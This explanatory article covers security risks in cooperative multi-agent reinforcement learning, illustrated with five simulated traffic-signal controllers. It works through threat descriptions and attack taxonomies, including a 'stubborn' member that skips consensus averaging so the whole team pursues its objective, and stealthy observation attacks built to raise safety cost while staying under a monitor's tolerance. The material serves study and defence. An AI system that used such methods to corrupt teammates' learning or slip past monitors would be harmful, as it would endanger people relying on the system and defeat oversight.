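# Security risks of decentralised training and exploration in cooperative multi-agent learning

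## How a team of agents learns together

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to increase a shared reward or the sum of their individual rewards. An agent is a learner that observes, acts, and adjusts its behaviour according to the reward that follows. Researchers have proposed such teams for traffic signals, power grids, drones and mobile robots, often because a central controller would be costly to install or would have to communicate with too many devices at once. The agents try actions whose effects they do not yet know, often exchange what they have learned, and act on only a partial view of their environment. Anyone who can alter one agent's actions, messages or view can therefore also alter what its teammates learn.

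### Five signals on one road

Take a road with five junctions, numbered 1 to 5 in the direction of travel, and a signal controller at each. Every ten seconds a controller chooses between two actions: green for the main road or green for the side street. Its detectors count the vehicles waiting at its own junction and nowhere else. The operator wants short queues along the whole road, so after each step all five controllers receive the same reward, which is minus the total number of vehicles waiting. With 4, 7, 2, 9 and 3 vehicles at the five junctions, the reward is −25. (The road is imaginary, and so are its numbers.)

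A controller's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the controller has observed into an action. A policy that maximised only the next reward would manage traffic badly, because a long green at junction 2 can clear that junction now and congest junction 3 half a minute later. Learning algorithms therefore aim to maximise the *team return*, the total reward the team collects over an episode, usually with later rewards weighted a little less by a discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.9, successive rewards of −25, −22 and −20 add up to −25 − 19.8 − 16.2 = −61. A *value estimate* is a prediction of this sum, usually written V if it is for a given situation and Q if it is for a given situation and action.

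Many algorithms keep the policy and the value estimate as separate components. The policy is then the *actor*, and the value estimate, which serves to judge the actor's choices, is the *critic*. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple version of the update. After each step the algorithm compares the critic's old prediction with what happened:

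δ = r + γV(h′) − V(h)

Here r is the reward, h is the controller's history before the step and h′ is its history after. Suppose the critic at junction 3 predicted −200, the step brought −25, and the critic now predicts −180 from here on. Then δ = −25 − 162 + 200 = 13, so the step went better than predicted. With a learning rate of 0.1, the critic's old prediction moves part of the way towards the new evidence, from −200 to −198.7. The action just taken also becomes more likely. If the actor is a single weight passed through a logistic curve, with two equally likely actions and a learning rate of 0.01, the probability of repeating the action rises from 0.5 to about 0.516.

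This update credits controller 3's choice when the step goes well, even if the queues shrank because of something controller 1 did. Over many steps, such misplaced credit tends to average out, but a learner in a team still gets a noisier signal than a learner on its own.

### The formal model

The standard model of this situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), which Amato (2024) writes as the tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩.

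| Element | Meaning | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| I | The set of agents | The five controllers |
| S | The states of the world, with a distribution over starting states | Every vehicle's position and speed, every signal's colour |
| Aᵢ | The actions open to agent i | Main-road green or side-street green, hence 2⁵ = 32 joint actions |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the state and the joint action | How traffic moves under the five signals |
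| R | The reward for a state and a joint action | Minus the number of vehicles waiting |
| Oᵢ | The observations agent i can receive | Two queues, each short, medium or long: nine possibilities |
| O | The probability of each joint observation, given the joint action and the state it led to | Detector readings, errors included |
| H | The horizon, or number of steps in an episode | 360 steps for one hour |
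| γ | The discount factor | 0.9 |

Most work uses either the horizon or the discount factor, not both. A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy per agent. Each local policy chooses actions based on that agent's own history of observations and actions. The reward is not an input to the policy. Only the learning algorithm needs it, so a trained controller can run without receiving rewards.

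Restricting each policy to local information makes the problem very hard to solve exactly. In the first three steps, or half a minute of traffic, a controller can face 1 + 9 + 81 = 91 different observation histories, and a deterministic policy has to fix an action for each. That gives 2⁹¹ policies per controller, about 2.5 × 10²⁷, and around 10¹³⁷ for the team. Finding an optimal solution to a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which means it takes roughly doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas a problem with one decision-maker and a full view takes polynomial time. Practical algorithms approximate, and any guarantees they have are usually for a local optimum, meaning a joint policy that small changes cannot improve.

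### Three ways to train the team

Under fully *centralised* training and execution, one computer collects all five observations, picks all five actions and sends each junction its action. The team becomes a single agent with a large action set, so any single-agent method can train it. But the action set doubles with every junction added, from 32 joint actions for five junctions to more than a million for twenty. The links to the central computer must also keep working for as long as the signals are in operation.

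*Centralised training with decentralised execution* uses a central computer only for training, typically inside a simulator. The training algorithm can use every controller's history and actions, and perhaps the true state of the road. After training, each controller runs on its own detectors, and the critic is removed or ignored, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Both that book and the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) call this the dominant arrangement. The survey adds that training still depends on central infrastructure, which a fully distributed or privacy-sensitive system may not be able to provide.

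A central critic can use central data to address the credit problem described above. The COMA algorithm takes the joint value estimate and subtracts the value the team would expect if one agent redrew its action from its policy while its teammates' actions stayed the same. Other algorithms use central data to split the joint value among the agents. The simplest, VDN, approximates it by a sum of local estimates, Q(h, a) ≈ ΣQᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ). A sum is largest when each of its terms is largest, so five agents can each choose between two actions separately instead of searching through 32 combinations. However, a sum cannot represent cases where the value of a green light at junction 2 depends on what junction 3 is doing at the same time, and such cases are common on real roads.

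Giving a central critic more information can also do harm. Amato warns against critics that take the true state as input and drop the agents' histories, a popular design that he calls unsound for partially observable problems. For example, a short green at junction 3 might be worth giving just to find out whether a column of vehicles is approaching. A critic that takes the full state as input assigns no value to finding this out, so the actor will not learn to do it.

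In *decentralised* training, the agents update their own policies and no trusted central computer sees all the data. How much the agents exchange varies widely. *Independent learners* send each other nothing, and each runs a single-agent algorithm that treats its teammates as part of the environment. On the example road, they still need something to broadcast the shared reward, because no controller can measure the total queue from its own junction.

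*Learners that average estimates with neighbours* avoid the broadcast. In *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018), each agent keeps its reward private (here, its own queue), and the team aims to raise the average reward. Each agent updates its critic from its own reward and then performs a consensus step, which replaces the critic's parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'. Through repeated averaging, information about junction 5 reaches junction 1, although the two never exchange a message. The paper proves that its algorithms converge when the critics are linear functions. The proof also assumes that every agent observes the global state and everyone's actions, which the five controllers do not, so it does not directly apply to the example. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents*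 (2025) uses the same kind of averaging in a deep-learning algorithm.

*Learners that pool experience* exchange raw records of what each agent observed, what it did, what reward followed and what it observed next. Each teammate can then train on the whole pool. Amato describes a more limited version in which the agents share only the seed of a random number generator. Each agent stores its own records under common episode and step numbers, and the shared seed makes them all replay the same moments. Replay from separate memories had worked badly because the agents were learning from different parts of the past. Agents share more under parameter sharing, where they all use one network and everybody's data updates it.

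| Arrangement | Each agent sends in training | Each agent receives in training | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Its observations | Its actions | The same exchange continues |
| Centralised training, decentralised execution | Its observations and actions | An updated policy | No exchange, unless the policy includes messages |
| Independent learners | Nothing | The team reward | No exchange |
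| Averaging with neighbours | Its critic's estimates | Neighbours' estimates, its own reward | Exchange lasts as long as learning does |
| Pooled experience | Its records | Teammates' records | No exchange, unless learning continues |

Researchers use "decentralised" differently. Amato reserves it for learners that exchange nothing, calls averaging learners "networked" or "distributed", and counts parameter sharing as centralised training because the shared network is a central component. Zhang and colleagues call their averaging learners fully decentralised. Their wider usage is more helpful for security, which depends on whether any trusted machine holds enough data to check the agents against each other.

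Amato reports that actor-critic methods trained with central critics and those trained with local critics are equivalent in theory, under mild assumptions, and often perform about the same in experiments, although the central version sometimes does worse. The equivalence holds only if all agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time on data from the same moments. Otherwise, the methods that have convergence guarantees lose them, though they may still work in some settings. Independent learners therefore rely on each other to follow the common procedure, even if they exchange no messages.

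### Exploration

Exploration means trying actions that don't currently seem best in order to learn their effects. Without it, a controller would always take the action with the highest estimated value and would never discover that an estimate was wrong. Under the most common rule, ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy), the controller takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε and picks an action uniformly at random with probability ε (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019, *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*).

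The random draw can also land on the action the controller estimates to be best, so with two actions and ε = 0.1, a controller departs from that action in 5% of steps. In a team of five such controllers, about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) of the joint actions the team learns from include at least one departure.

The right rate is hard to know in advance. Anastassacos and colleagues (2019) used 0.05 for moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and 0.1 for the choice of partner. Higher rates moved the population through its phases of learning faster but left it cooperating less, while lower rates stalled the shift to cooperation. Their agents were selfish, and a team with a common reward may respond differently, but the tension between learning fast and settling into stable behaviour is general.

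Actor-critic methods usually need no separate exploration rule because their policies are already random. The actor assigns each action a probability, such as 0.7 for a green light on the main road and 0.3 for one on the side street, and the controller picks an action at random using these probabilities. Every action keeps some chance of selection, and exploration fades as learning pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. When actions are continuous, such as setting a green light to last 31.5 seconds, an algorithm can add random noise to the chosen value instead. Some methods also give agents a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Kim, Choi and Han (2022), in *Strangeness-driven Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, computed this bonus from a network's errors in reconstructing each agent's new observation and predicting the new state of the world.

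### Why one agent's experiments change its teammates' problem

Kim and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difficulty with two drones that have the same local observation and take the same control action. Their next observations differ because their neighbours acted differently, so the environment appears inconsistent when judged from local observations alone.

On the road this can change which action is best. Suppose controller 2 estimates that its best action is to give the main road green, which sends a column of vehicles down to junction 3. Counting only the immediate effect on the road's total queue, a main-road green at junction 3 removes ten vehicles if the column has arrived and two if it has not. A side-street green removes seven either way. Early in training, controller 2 explores all the time (ε = 1) and sends the column in half of the steps. A main-road green at junction 3 then removes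 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 vehicles on average, so the side street is the better choice. Later, with ε down to 0.1, the column comes 95% of the time and the main-road green removes 9.6 on average. The best action at junction 3 changes when controller 2's exploration rate falls below 0.75, even though the junction, its traffic and its detectors stay the same.

This is called *non-stationarity*. An agent's teammates are part of its environment, so the environment changes as they do. An independent learner's estimate is in effect an average over what its teammates did during training, weighted by how often they did it, so old data can mislead it. If three quarters of controller 3's records date from the early phase, its estimate for the main-road green is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 9.6 = 6.9. This is just below 7, so the controller keeps favouring the side street after the reason for doing so has gone.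 Controller 4 is then learning in an environment that includes this choice.

Single-agent Q-learning repeatedly adjusts Q towards the reward plus the best value available next. It provably finds the best policy under modest conditions when the agent has a full view. According to Amato, it is an open question what would guarantee that independent Q-learners in a team converge, and what they would converge to. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the actor directly, do reach a local optimum, provided that the agents learn concurrently.

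Some algorithms are designed to be optimistic when teammates experiment. Hysteretic Q-learning uses a large learning rate when an outcome is better than expected and a small one when it is worse, because a bad outcome may only reflect a teammate's exploration. Suppose controller 3's estimate for the main-road green is 10, but only two vehicles clear because controller 2 is experimenting. An ordinary learner with a rate of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 9.2, while a hysteretic learner with a rate of 0.01 for bad outcomes lowers it to 9.92. This protects what the pair has learned about coordinating, but it also slows the learner's reaction when conditions have really worsened.

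### Acting on a partial view

Even after training ends and all five policies are fixed, each controller has to act without knowing the state of most of the road. If the approach to junction 3 is empty, there may be no traffic, or controller 2 may be holding a long queue at red. These cases call for different actions but give the same current detector reading. Policies therefore act on histories, since memory helps and a policy that reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse.

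Controller 3 also needs some idea of how controller 2 behaves to infer from memory what is happening at junction 2. Suppose there is an even chance that a column is waiting there, and enough time then passes for it to have arrived, but nothing comes. If controller 2 would have released a waiting column with probability 0.8, the chance that one is still there falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. If the release probability were only 0.3, the chance would be about 41%. A neural network does not normally do this calculation explicitly, but training builds the same dependence on controller 2's behaviour into its weights, so a policy trained beside one version of controller 2 can misjudge the traffic when paired with another.

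Controller 2 could remove the guesswork by sending its queue length. If communication were instant and noiseless and used no resources, the agents would do best to share all their observations at every step, which would make the problem centralised again. Real links have delays and limited capacity, so much of the research concerns what to send, when and to whom.

Pritz and Leung (2025), in *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, tried to train agents to cooperate without exchanging messages. For each agent, they first trained a model to infer the hidden state from that agent's own history, using a small set of recordings in which the true state was known. The agents then learned their policies separately, with the model's inference as an extra input. Pritz and Leung report faster learning and better final performance on cooperative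 grid-world tasks built to restrict what the agents can observe. These tasks are small simulations, and the underlying theory assumes a deterministic environment, which traffic is not. The inference model was also trained on recordings of agents acting at random, so it too carries assumptions about how teammates behave.

Even a perfect view of the road is sometimes not enough. Suppose two timing plans are equally good if controllers 2 and 3 follow the same one, but mixing them is worse than either. Each controller then estimates the same value for both plans and cannot tell from its estimates which one the other will pick, so the two must either exchange a message or have settled on a convention during training.

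## Describing the threat before testing anything

A convention between controllers 2 and 3 helps only as long as both follow it. Before testing what happens when one of them does not, an assessor needs to write down what the attacker can do, because robustness to one kind of attack is a poor guide to robustness to another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 82,000 experiments on simulated robot hands, quadrotors, traffic signals and power grids, with 13 kinds of disturbance. Policies that coped with altered actions across the whole team could still fail when noise affected one agent's observations. Teams that cooperated well in normal conditions also tended to withstand mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew.

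### Writing the description

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) describes an attacker by its knowledge, capability and objective. Capability needs more detail for a team than for a single model because a team has more places to attack. On the example road, an attacker could take over a controller, tamper with the link between two controllers, falsify a detector or corrupt the source of the rewards. The table gives one possible description of each, for an hour of 360 steps.

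| Compromised part | Phase | Attacker's knowledge | What the attacker can change | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller 2 (a team member) | Operation | All five policies, and what the team is about to do | Controller 2's own actions | Any step |
| Link from controller 2 to controller 3 | Training | The averaging rule, but nobody's rewards | The critic estimates that reach controller 3 | One message in ten |
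| Detector at junction 3 | Operation | Past readings and the actions that followed | The main-road count, by up to 2 vehicles | 36 steps |
| Reward broadcast | Training | The learning algorithm | The reported total queue, by up to 5 vehicles | Every step |

The way the team trains determines which rows apply. Learners that average estimates with their neighbours have no reward broadcast to corrupt, and independent learners don't share estimates that an attacker could alter. The phase also matters, because a false reward has no effect once learning has stopped. Controllers that keep learning while they run the signals are training and operating at once, so they remain vulnerable to training attacks for as long as the signals are in service.

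A *white-box* attacker has the policies' internal weights, while a *black-box* attacker lacks them and usually trains a substitute policy, since an input that misleads one policy often misleads another trained for the same task. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that earlier black-box attacks on cooperative teams, apart from plain noise, needed at least a record of observations and the actions that followed. The paper used 22 tasks to test attacks that need less information, and one of these attacks matched or beat attacks built by imitating the victim in several tasks. Keeping the weights secret is therefore weak protection. Zhu and colleagues assume a white-box attacker to examine the worst case. An assessor who has the weights should also start there, because extra knowledge can only help the attacker.

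Besides the number of steps attacked, *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) specifies which agent is the victim, how many of its incoming messages the attacker alters at each step, and how far each altered message may differ from the original. Suppose controller 3 receives a message from each of its four teammates at every step. An attacker who alters all of them changes 1,440 messages an hour, while one who alters one message at each of 36 chosen steps changes 36. The second attacker is much harder to notice, and may do similar damage if the steps are well chosen. Standen and colleagues knew of no earlier published work on the timing of attacks against multi-agent learners.

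The description should also set the number of compromised agents. Zhu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the extra safety cost that false observations can cause. The limit grows with the square of the number of compromised agents, but only in proportion to the size of the change in what each agent observes. Going from one compromised controller to two can quadruple the limit, while doubling the permitted detector error doubles it. The actual extra cost may be lower, but the limit suggests that an assessor should settle the number of compromised agents before the exact size of the error. Zhu and colleagues also pick the compromised agents at random, which makes comparisons between attacks fair. A real attacker would pick the junction that matters most, so the description for the road should allow for any of the five junctions being compromised.

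### What the published taxonomies cover

The most useful list for learning teams comes from Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK* (the title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a common label for reviews that organise a field). Their review of 57 papers distinguishes five attack vectors:

- *Action perturbation* changes the action an agent has chosen.
- *Observation perturbation* changes what an agent senses.
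- *Communication perturbation* changes a message on its way between agents.
- *Malicious communications* are new messages that the attacker writes and sends.
- *Natural adversarial examples* are situations that the attacker brings about through ordinary actions in the environment, and that the victim's policy handles badly.

The evidence behind the list is uneven. The review found many papers on observation perturbation but only two on each communication vector. It describes natural adversarial examples as the easiest vector for an attacker to gain access to and the least effective, but this is based on judgement rather than a measured comparison.

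They also point out that the Dec-POMDP cannot represent an attacker, because all its agents receive the same reward. They start instead from a partially observable stochastic game, in which each agent has its own reward, so an attacker can gain when the team loses. They add functions for the tempo of the attack (which steps), its magnitude (how large a change) and, for observations, its scope (which parts). For the detector in the table, the tempo is 36 steps, the magnitude is 2 vehicles and the scope is the main-road count.

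The 2023 review covers only attacks during operation. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists what earlier poisoning attacks altered during training: rewards, how the environment moves between states, actions, or whole records of observation, action and reward. Neither list includes the estimates that neighbours exchange in a consensus step. An assessor has to add them from research on distributed and federated learning, where dishonest updates are a standard concern.

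Two taxonomies classify attacks by other features. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on teams of language-model agents and classifies attacks by where the attacker starts: outside the system, as an authorised user, as a member, or in shared infrastructure. It also requires a threat description to state the attacker's capabilities, how long its access lasts, and who and what the defender wants to protect. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) classifies attacks by the part of the system they affect, the boundary they cross and the security property they violate, with physical safety as a separate property for systems that act in the physical world. None of these works is about traffic signals, so the table below applies their definitions by analogy.

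| Attack on the road | Vector (Standen and colleagues, 2023) | Starting position (Yang and colleagues) | Boundary (*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller 2 gives harmful greens | Action perturbation | Member | Agent–environment |
| False estimates on the link, in training | None | Infrastructure | Agent–agent |
| False detector reading | Observation perturbation | Outside or infrastructure | Agent–environment |
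| False reward broadcast, in training | None | Infrastructure | Infrastructure |

An attacker can falsify the detector's count by parking a van over the sensor or by breaking into the network that carries the readings. Both are observation perturbations, but a fence might stop the first and encryption the second, so that label alone is not enough to describe the threat. A sensible description for the road would take the starting position from Yang and colleagues, the vector, tempo and magnitude from Standen and colleagues, and the training attacks from the poisoning literature.

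General security frameworks are a weaker starting point. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 of them against 193 threats in nine categories. The frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism (behaviour that varies between runs under the same conditions), averaging 1.23 on a three-point scale. The best framework overall, from the software-security organisation OWASP, reached 65.3% coverage. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) identifies gaps in another OWASP guide and proposes further classes of threat. The scores are rough, since Nguyen and colleagues drafted their threats with generative AI and had tool-using language-model agents in mind. Still, many of the frameworks are based on the assumption that a program follows a fixed path, which is not true of a controller that explores.

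### Differences from a single model and from a replicated system

Engineers often protect a conventional distributed system by running the same computation on several machines and comparing the results. If three machines add up the five queues and report 25, 25 and 31, the third is probably faulty or compromised. The check works because the machines have the same input and the computation is deterministic, so all honest machines give the same answer.

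Learning controllers have no such reference answer. If the critics at junctions 2, 3 and 4 predict returns of −60, −85 and −140, all three may be honest, because each has its own reward, reads its own detectors and has taken partly random actions. This randomness can also hide an attack. An honest controller that explores at ε = 0.1 departs from its preferred action about 18 times an hour. Counting departures would not reveal a compromised controller that departs just as often, but only when a column of vehicles is about to arrive.

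Better records would solve part of the problem. If controller 2 logged its observations, its policy weights and the seed of its random number generator, another machine could replay its decisions and check them. But if controller 2 produces the log, the replay can't show whether the logged observations are accurate. Separate detectors at the same junction would help more.

The comparison with a single trained model is less stark, since attackers can also poison that model's training data or alter its inputs. To find out what the team adds, Yang and colleagues suggest repeating the attack with the interaction removed. Suppose a false reading at junction 3 adds 4 vehicles to the road's total queue when the other four signals run on fixed timers. If it also adds 4 when all five learned policies are running, the team has inherited the weakness from one member. If it adds 15, interaction has amplified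 the weakness. If it adds nothing with the timers and 15 with the learned policies, the combination has created the weakness. The test does not work for attacks with no single-agent counterpart, such as two controllers colluding to pull a neighbour's average in one direction, because removing the interaction also removes the attack.

The lack of a reference answer is partly a difference of degree, because federated supervised learning has the same type of problem. There, many participants train one shared model by sending updates computed from private data. The server cannot recompute those updates, and a dishonest participant can send poisoned ones. The problem is harder for a team that averages estimates without a server, because each controller sees only what its neighbours send.

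Cooperative multi-agent learning differs in kind from federated learning because team members change one another's experience by acting. A participant in a federated photo classifier cannot alter the photos on someone else's phone. Controller 2, however, can hold back traffic during training, so that controller 3 collects accurate records of an empty road and learns the wrong timing from them. Checking those records would find no errors. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* studies this sort of attacker, who influences a learner through the other agent's policy without directly altering the learner's rewards or observations.

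Compromised team members also keep acting after training. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, argue that filtering corrupted messages is therefore not enough, because the actions themselves cause the damage. Conventional industrial control has the same problem when a valve is hijacked, but a replicated calculation does not.

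Schroeder de Witt (2025) argues more broadly in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that interacting AI agents have vulnerabilities fundamentally different from those of traditional systems. Part of the argument depends on agents communicating in free-form language, so it does not apply to controllers that exchange fixed lists of numbers. The rest of the argument, that securing each agent separately misses threats that arise between them, also applies to road traffic.

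### Choosing the measure of harm

The simplest measure of an attack's harm is lost team return. It is better than counting the actions an attack changes, since a victim may switch to another action that works equally well. But an attack can do harm without lowering the return. Suppose an attack changes the earlier queues of 4, 7, 2, 9 and 3 vehicles to 4, 2, 2, 14 and 3. The reward is still −25, but if the road behind junction 4 has room for only ten vehicles before a railway crossing, four vehicles are now waiting on or beyond the tracks.

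Zhu and colleagues designed an attack for this situation. They count safety violations as a separate cost, and call an attack effective if it raises that cost and stealthy if the return drops by no more than a monitor would tolerate. Across several benchmarks, their attack preserved the task reward and raised the safety cost more than earlier observation attacks did. If a team can hurt people or damage equipment, the assessor should therefore measure safety separately, even if the reward already penalises violations.

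Recovery can also matter. Li and colleagues use *robustness* for the return during a disturbance and *resilience* for the return after it ends, starting from the disturbed state. A road that becomes badly congested during an attack but clears within five minutes may be preferable to one that is slightly less congested but stays jammed for an hour.

All these measures depend on which attacks the assessor happens to try. The *security value* instead uses the worst attack that the threat description permits. Sun and Wang define it for a policy π as

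W(π) = min over attacks q of E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

Here r₁ to r_H are the team's rewards over the episode, and q is any rule the compromised members might use to replace their own actions. The security value is the team return that π guarantees on average over chance events, whatever those members do. It is undefined until one specifies which members are compromised and what they know.

Suppose controller 3 can either rely on controller 2 to send its columns on time or hedge with a timing that works tolerably whether or not it does. Payoffs are in points of team return.

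| Policy | Controller 2 helps | Controller 2 harms | Security value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedge | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Without an attack, relying scores 3 points more than hedging, so ordinary training would settle on relying. But hedging guarantees 5 points, and relying has no such guarantee. To get the guarantee, a team that hedges gives up 3 points whenever controller 2 is honest.

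Whether hedging is worth the reward it gives up depends on the threat. If controller 2 does harm with probability p, relying on it yields 10 − 10p on average and hedging yields 7 − 2p, so hedging is better only when p exceeds 37.5%. If the controller fails at random in 10% of cases, relying is still better, with an average of 9 against 6.8. But an attacker who controls the junction can do harm every time, so the choice should not then be based on the average over random failures.

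The security value can also depend on what the attacker knows. Suppose the team must pick plan A or plan B, each worth 10 points. Controller 2 can reduce plan A to 0 only by giving the main road a green light, and plan B only by giving the side street one. If the attacker sees the plan before acting, the team can guarantee only 0. If the attacker must act without seeing the plan, the team can toss a coin and guarantee an average of 5. Sun and Wang prove more generally that the team loses nothing by choosing its actions without randomness when the attacker sees the plan, but may need to randomise when the attacker doesn't. Their proof assumes a central policy and a state that everyone can see, and the five controllers have neither. They also show that a team cannot always learn its security value from experience.

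## Checking how agents share what they have learned

In a team that averages estimates, each agent learns partly from its neighbours' experience. A compromised agent can corrupt that part of the learning without taking any harmful action in the environment. It can do this even while sending its actual estimates, by ignoring the ones it receives.

### The consensus actor-critic algorithm

Most research on this attack starts from an algorithm by Zhang and colleagues. Each agent keeps a critic V and a second estimate R̄, which predicts the team's average reward for a given situation and joint action. One round of the discounted version has four steps.

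1. *Local reward and critic update.* The agent receives its own reward r and moves R̄ towards it. It also computes δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), now with global states s and s′ instead of histories, and adjusts V by a fraction of δ.
2. *Actor update.* The agent computes Δ = R̄ + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the estimated team reward in place of its own. If Δ is positive, the action just taken becomes more likely.
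3. *Sending.* The agent sends its updated V and R̄ to its neighbours. Its reward and its policy stay private.
4. *Averaging.* The agent applies the consensus step to both V and R̄, averaging them with its neighbours' versions.

Suppose the queues are again 4, 7, 2, 9 and 3 vehicles, but each controller's reward is now minus its own queue, so the team's average reward is −5. All five controllers hold an estimate R̄ of −4.5 and learn at a rate of 0.1. Controller 3, whose reward is −2, raises its estimate to −4.25, while controller 4, whose reward is −9, lowers its estimate to −4.95. Both updates are biased because each controller sees only its own queue. But the five new estimates average −4.55, the same estimate a controller would reach if it knew the team's average reward. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, likewise describe the averaging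 step as correcting a bias that local updates cannot avoid.

Each actor then learns from these estimates. Suppose controller 3's critic predicted −50 before the step and predicts −48 after it. With γ = 0.9, its own reward of −2 gives δ = −2 − 43.2 + 50 = 4.8, while the team estimate of −4.5 gives Δ = 2.3. The action was better for junction 3 than for the road, and the actor is updated using the smaller figure. Whoever controls the shared estimates therefore controls which actions every actor learns to favour. Because rewards stay private, no neighbour can check the reward behind an estimate.

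The averaging weights must meet two conditions. Each agent's weights must add up to 1, which the agent can ensure by itself. The total weight the team gives each member must also be 1 on average, which depends on everyone taking part. If all five controllers use weights of 1/5, the second condition holds. If controller 2 instead uses only its own values, its total weight rises to 1.8 (4 × 1/5 + 1) and everyone else's falls to 0.8.

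### One member that skips the averaging

Zhang and colleagues listed robustness against malicious attacks among the advantages of their design, which has no central controller to attack. But Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proved that a single member can make the whole team pursue that member's own objective. This stubborn member updates its estimates from its own rewards and sends them out as usual, but skips the averaging step. With probability 1, every other agent's V and R̄ then converge to the values the stubborn member would learn from only its own rewards. The agents' policies depend on these estimates, so the team ends up at a local optimum of the stubborn member's objective, to the accuracy that the estimates allow.

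That objective can be anything the attacker can write as a reward. If controller 2's reward counts only its own queue, the other controllers learn to keep junction 2 clear, even when this makes traffic worse on the rest of the road. If the attacker rewards it for long queues, they learn to cause congestion.

The theorem assumes exactly one such member, which sends the same values to all its neighbours. V and R̄ must be linear functions of features that all agents share, and the network must be connected, at least on average over time. Learning rates must shrink towards zero, and the actors must learn more slowly than the critics. Like the original convergence proof, the theorem also assumes that every agent observes the global state.

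A simple example with one number per agent and no learning shows the mechanism. Four honest agents start at 0, the stubborn one stays at 10, and all weights are 1/5. The honest agents hold (4 × 0 + 10)/5 = 2 after one round, (4 × 2 + 10)/5 = 3.6 after two, 4.88 after three, and about 8.9 after ten. Their distance from 10 shrinks by a fifth every round. If the stubborn agent had averaged as well, all five would have reached 2 in the first round and stayed there.

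Adding honest agents only slows this down. With 99 honest agents and weights of 1/100, their value is still about 1 after ten rounds, but it passes 5 in round 69 and keeps rising.

The proof extends this to agents that are learning. Because policies change slowly, it can treat them as fixed while the estimates settle. It first shows that the estimates stay bounded. The stubborn member takes in nothing from the others, so its estimates develop like those of an agent learning alone and converge to a point that its own rewards determine. Averaging keeps its full effect in every round, while the changes from new rewards shrink with the learning rate, so the disagreement between agents disappears. The other agents' estimates must therefore converge to the same point as the stubborn member's.

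In this example, the honest agents are pulled all the way to 10 only because their learning rate shrinks. If the rate is constant, so that before each averaging step they move their number a fixed fraction α of the way back to 0, the value that their own rewards support, they settle at 2/(1 − 0.8(1 − α)). This is about 7.1 for α = 0.1 and 9.6 for α = 0.01.

This could also happen without an attacker. If a controller's receiver fails but its transmitter still works, it keeps sending estimates but takes none in.

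### What the simulations tested

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta also simulated the attack with five agents on a 6 by 6 grid. Each agent had to reach its own target square, and lost points for its distance from the target and for collisions. All the agents could communicate with each other, the averaging weights were 1/5, and agent 1 skipped the averaging. The agents trained for 200 episodes of at most 1,000 steps. Without the attack, all five learned to reach their targets. With it, agent 1 learned a near-optimal policy and the other four performed poorly. In the final positions the paper shows, only agent 1 is on its target.

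The experiment shows that the effect can occur, but gives little evidence of how large or common it is. The agents used neural networks, which the theorem does not cover, and the paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds. It tested only one communication network, in which all agents were connected and each knew every position. The stubborn agent was also only selfish. It was rewarded for reaching its own square, and its reward was not designed to do harm.

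A follow-up by Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021), *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, filled some of these gaps. It used a similar grid task with one-way links, 10,000 episodes of 20 steps and five random seeds per scenario. One member misbehaved in each attack scenario:

- A *greedy* member sent its estimates and took in none, as in the theorem.
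- A *faulty* member sent the same constant values throughout.
- A *strategic* member knew the whole problem and trained two critics. It used a private one to pursue its own target, and trained the one it shared on the negative of its teammates' average reward.

With plain averaging, the honest agents did badly in all three cases, and the strategic member drove them to minimise their own returns. The faulty member should perhaps worry an operator most, because a frozen memory chip could produce the same behaviour.

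An attacker may not need to control any member of the team. Lee and Panagou retested the unprotected algorithm with ten honest agents that had to form a circle around a landmark. The attacker added an offset to the parameters sent over one or two of the links at a single agent. Over five random seeds, the team settled at a visibly lower reward than without the attack. In all three studies the agents were simulated and could see the global state, so this attack remains untested on agents with partial views.

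### Poisoning a shared policy through one local environment

In *federated reinforcement learning*, agents share what they learn through a server, as in federated supervised learning, instead of exchanging it with their neighbours. For example, a company might run the same signal controller at similar junctions in five towns. Each controller trains on its own traffic for a number of steps, then sends its policy to the server. The server averages the five policies and sends the result back, and every controller starts the next round from it.

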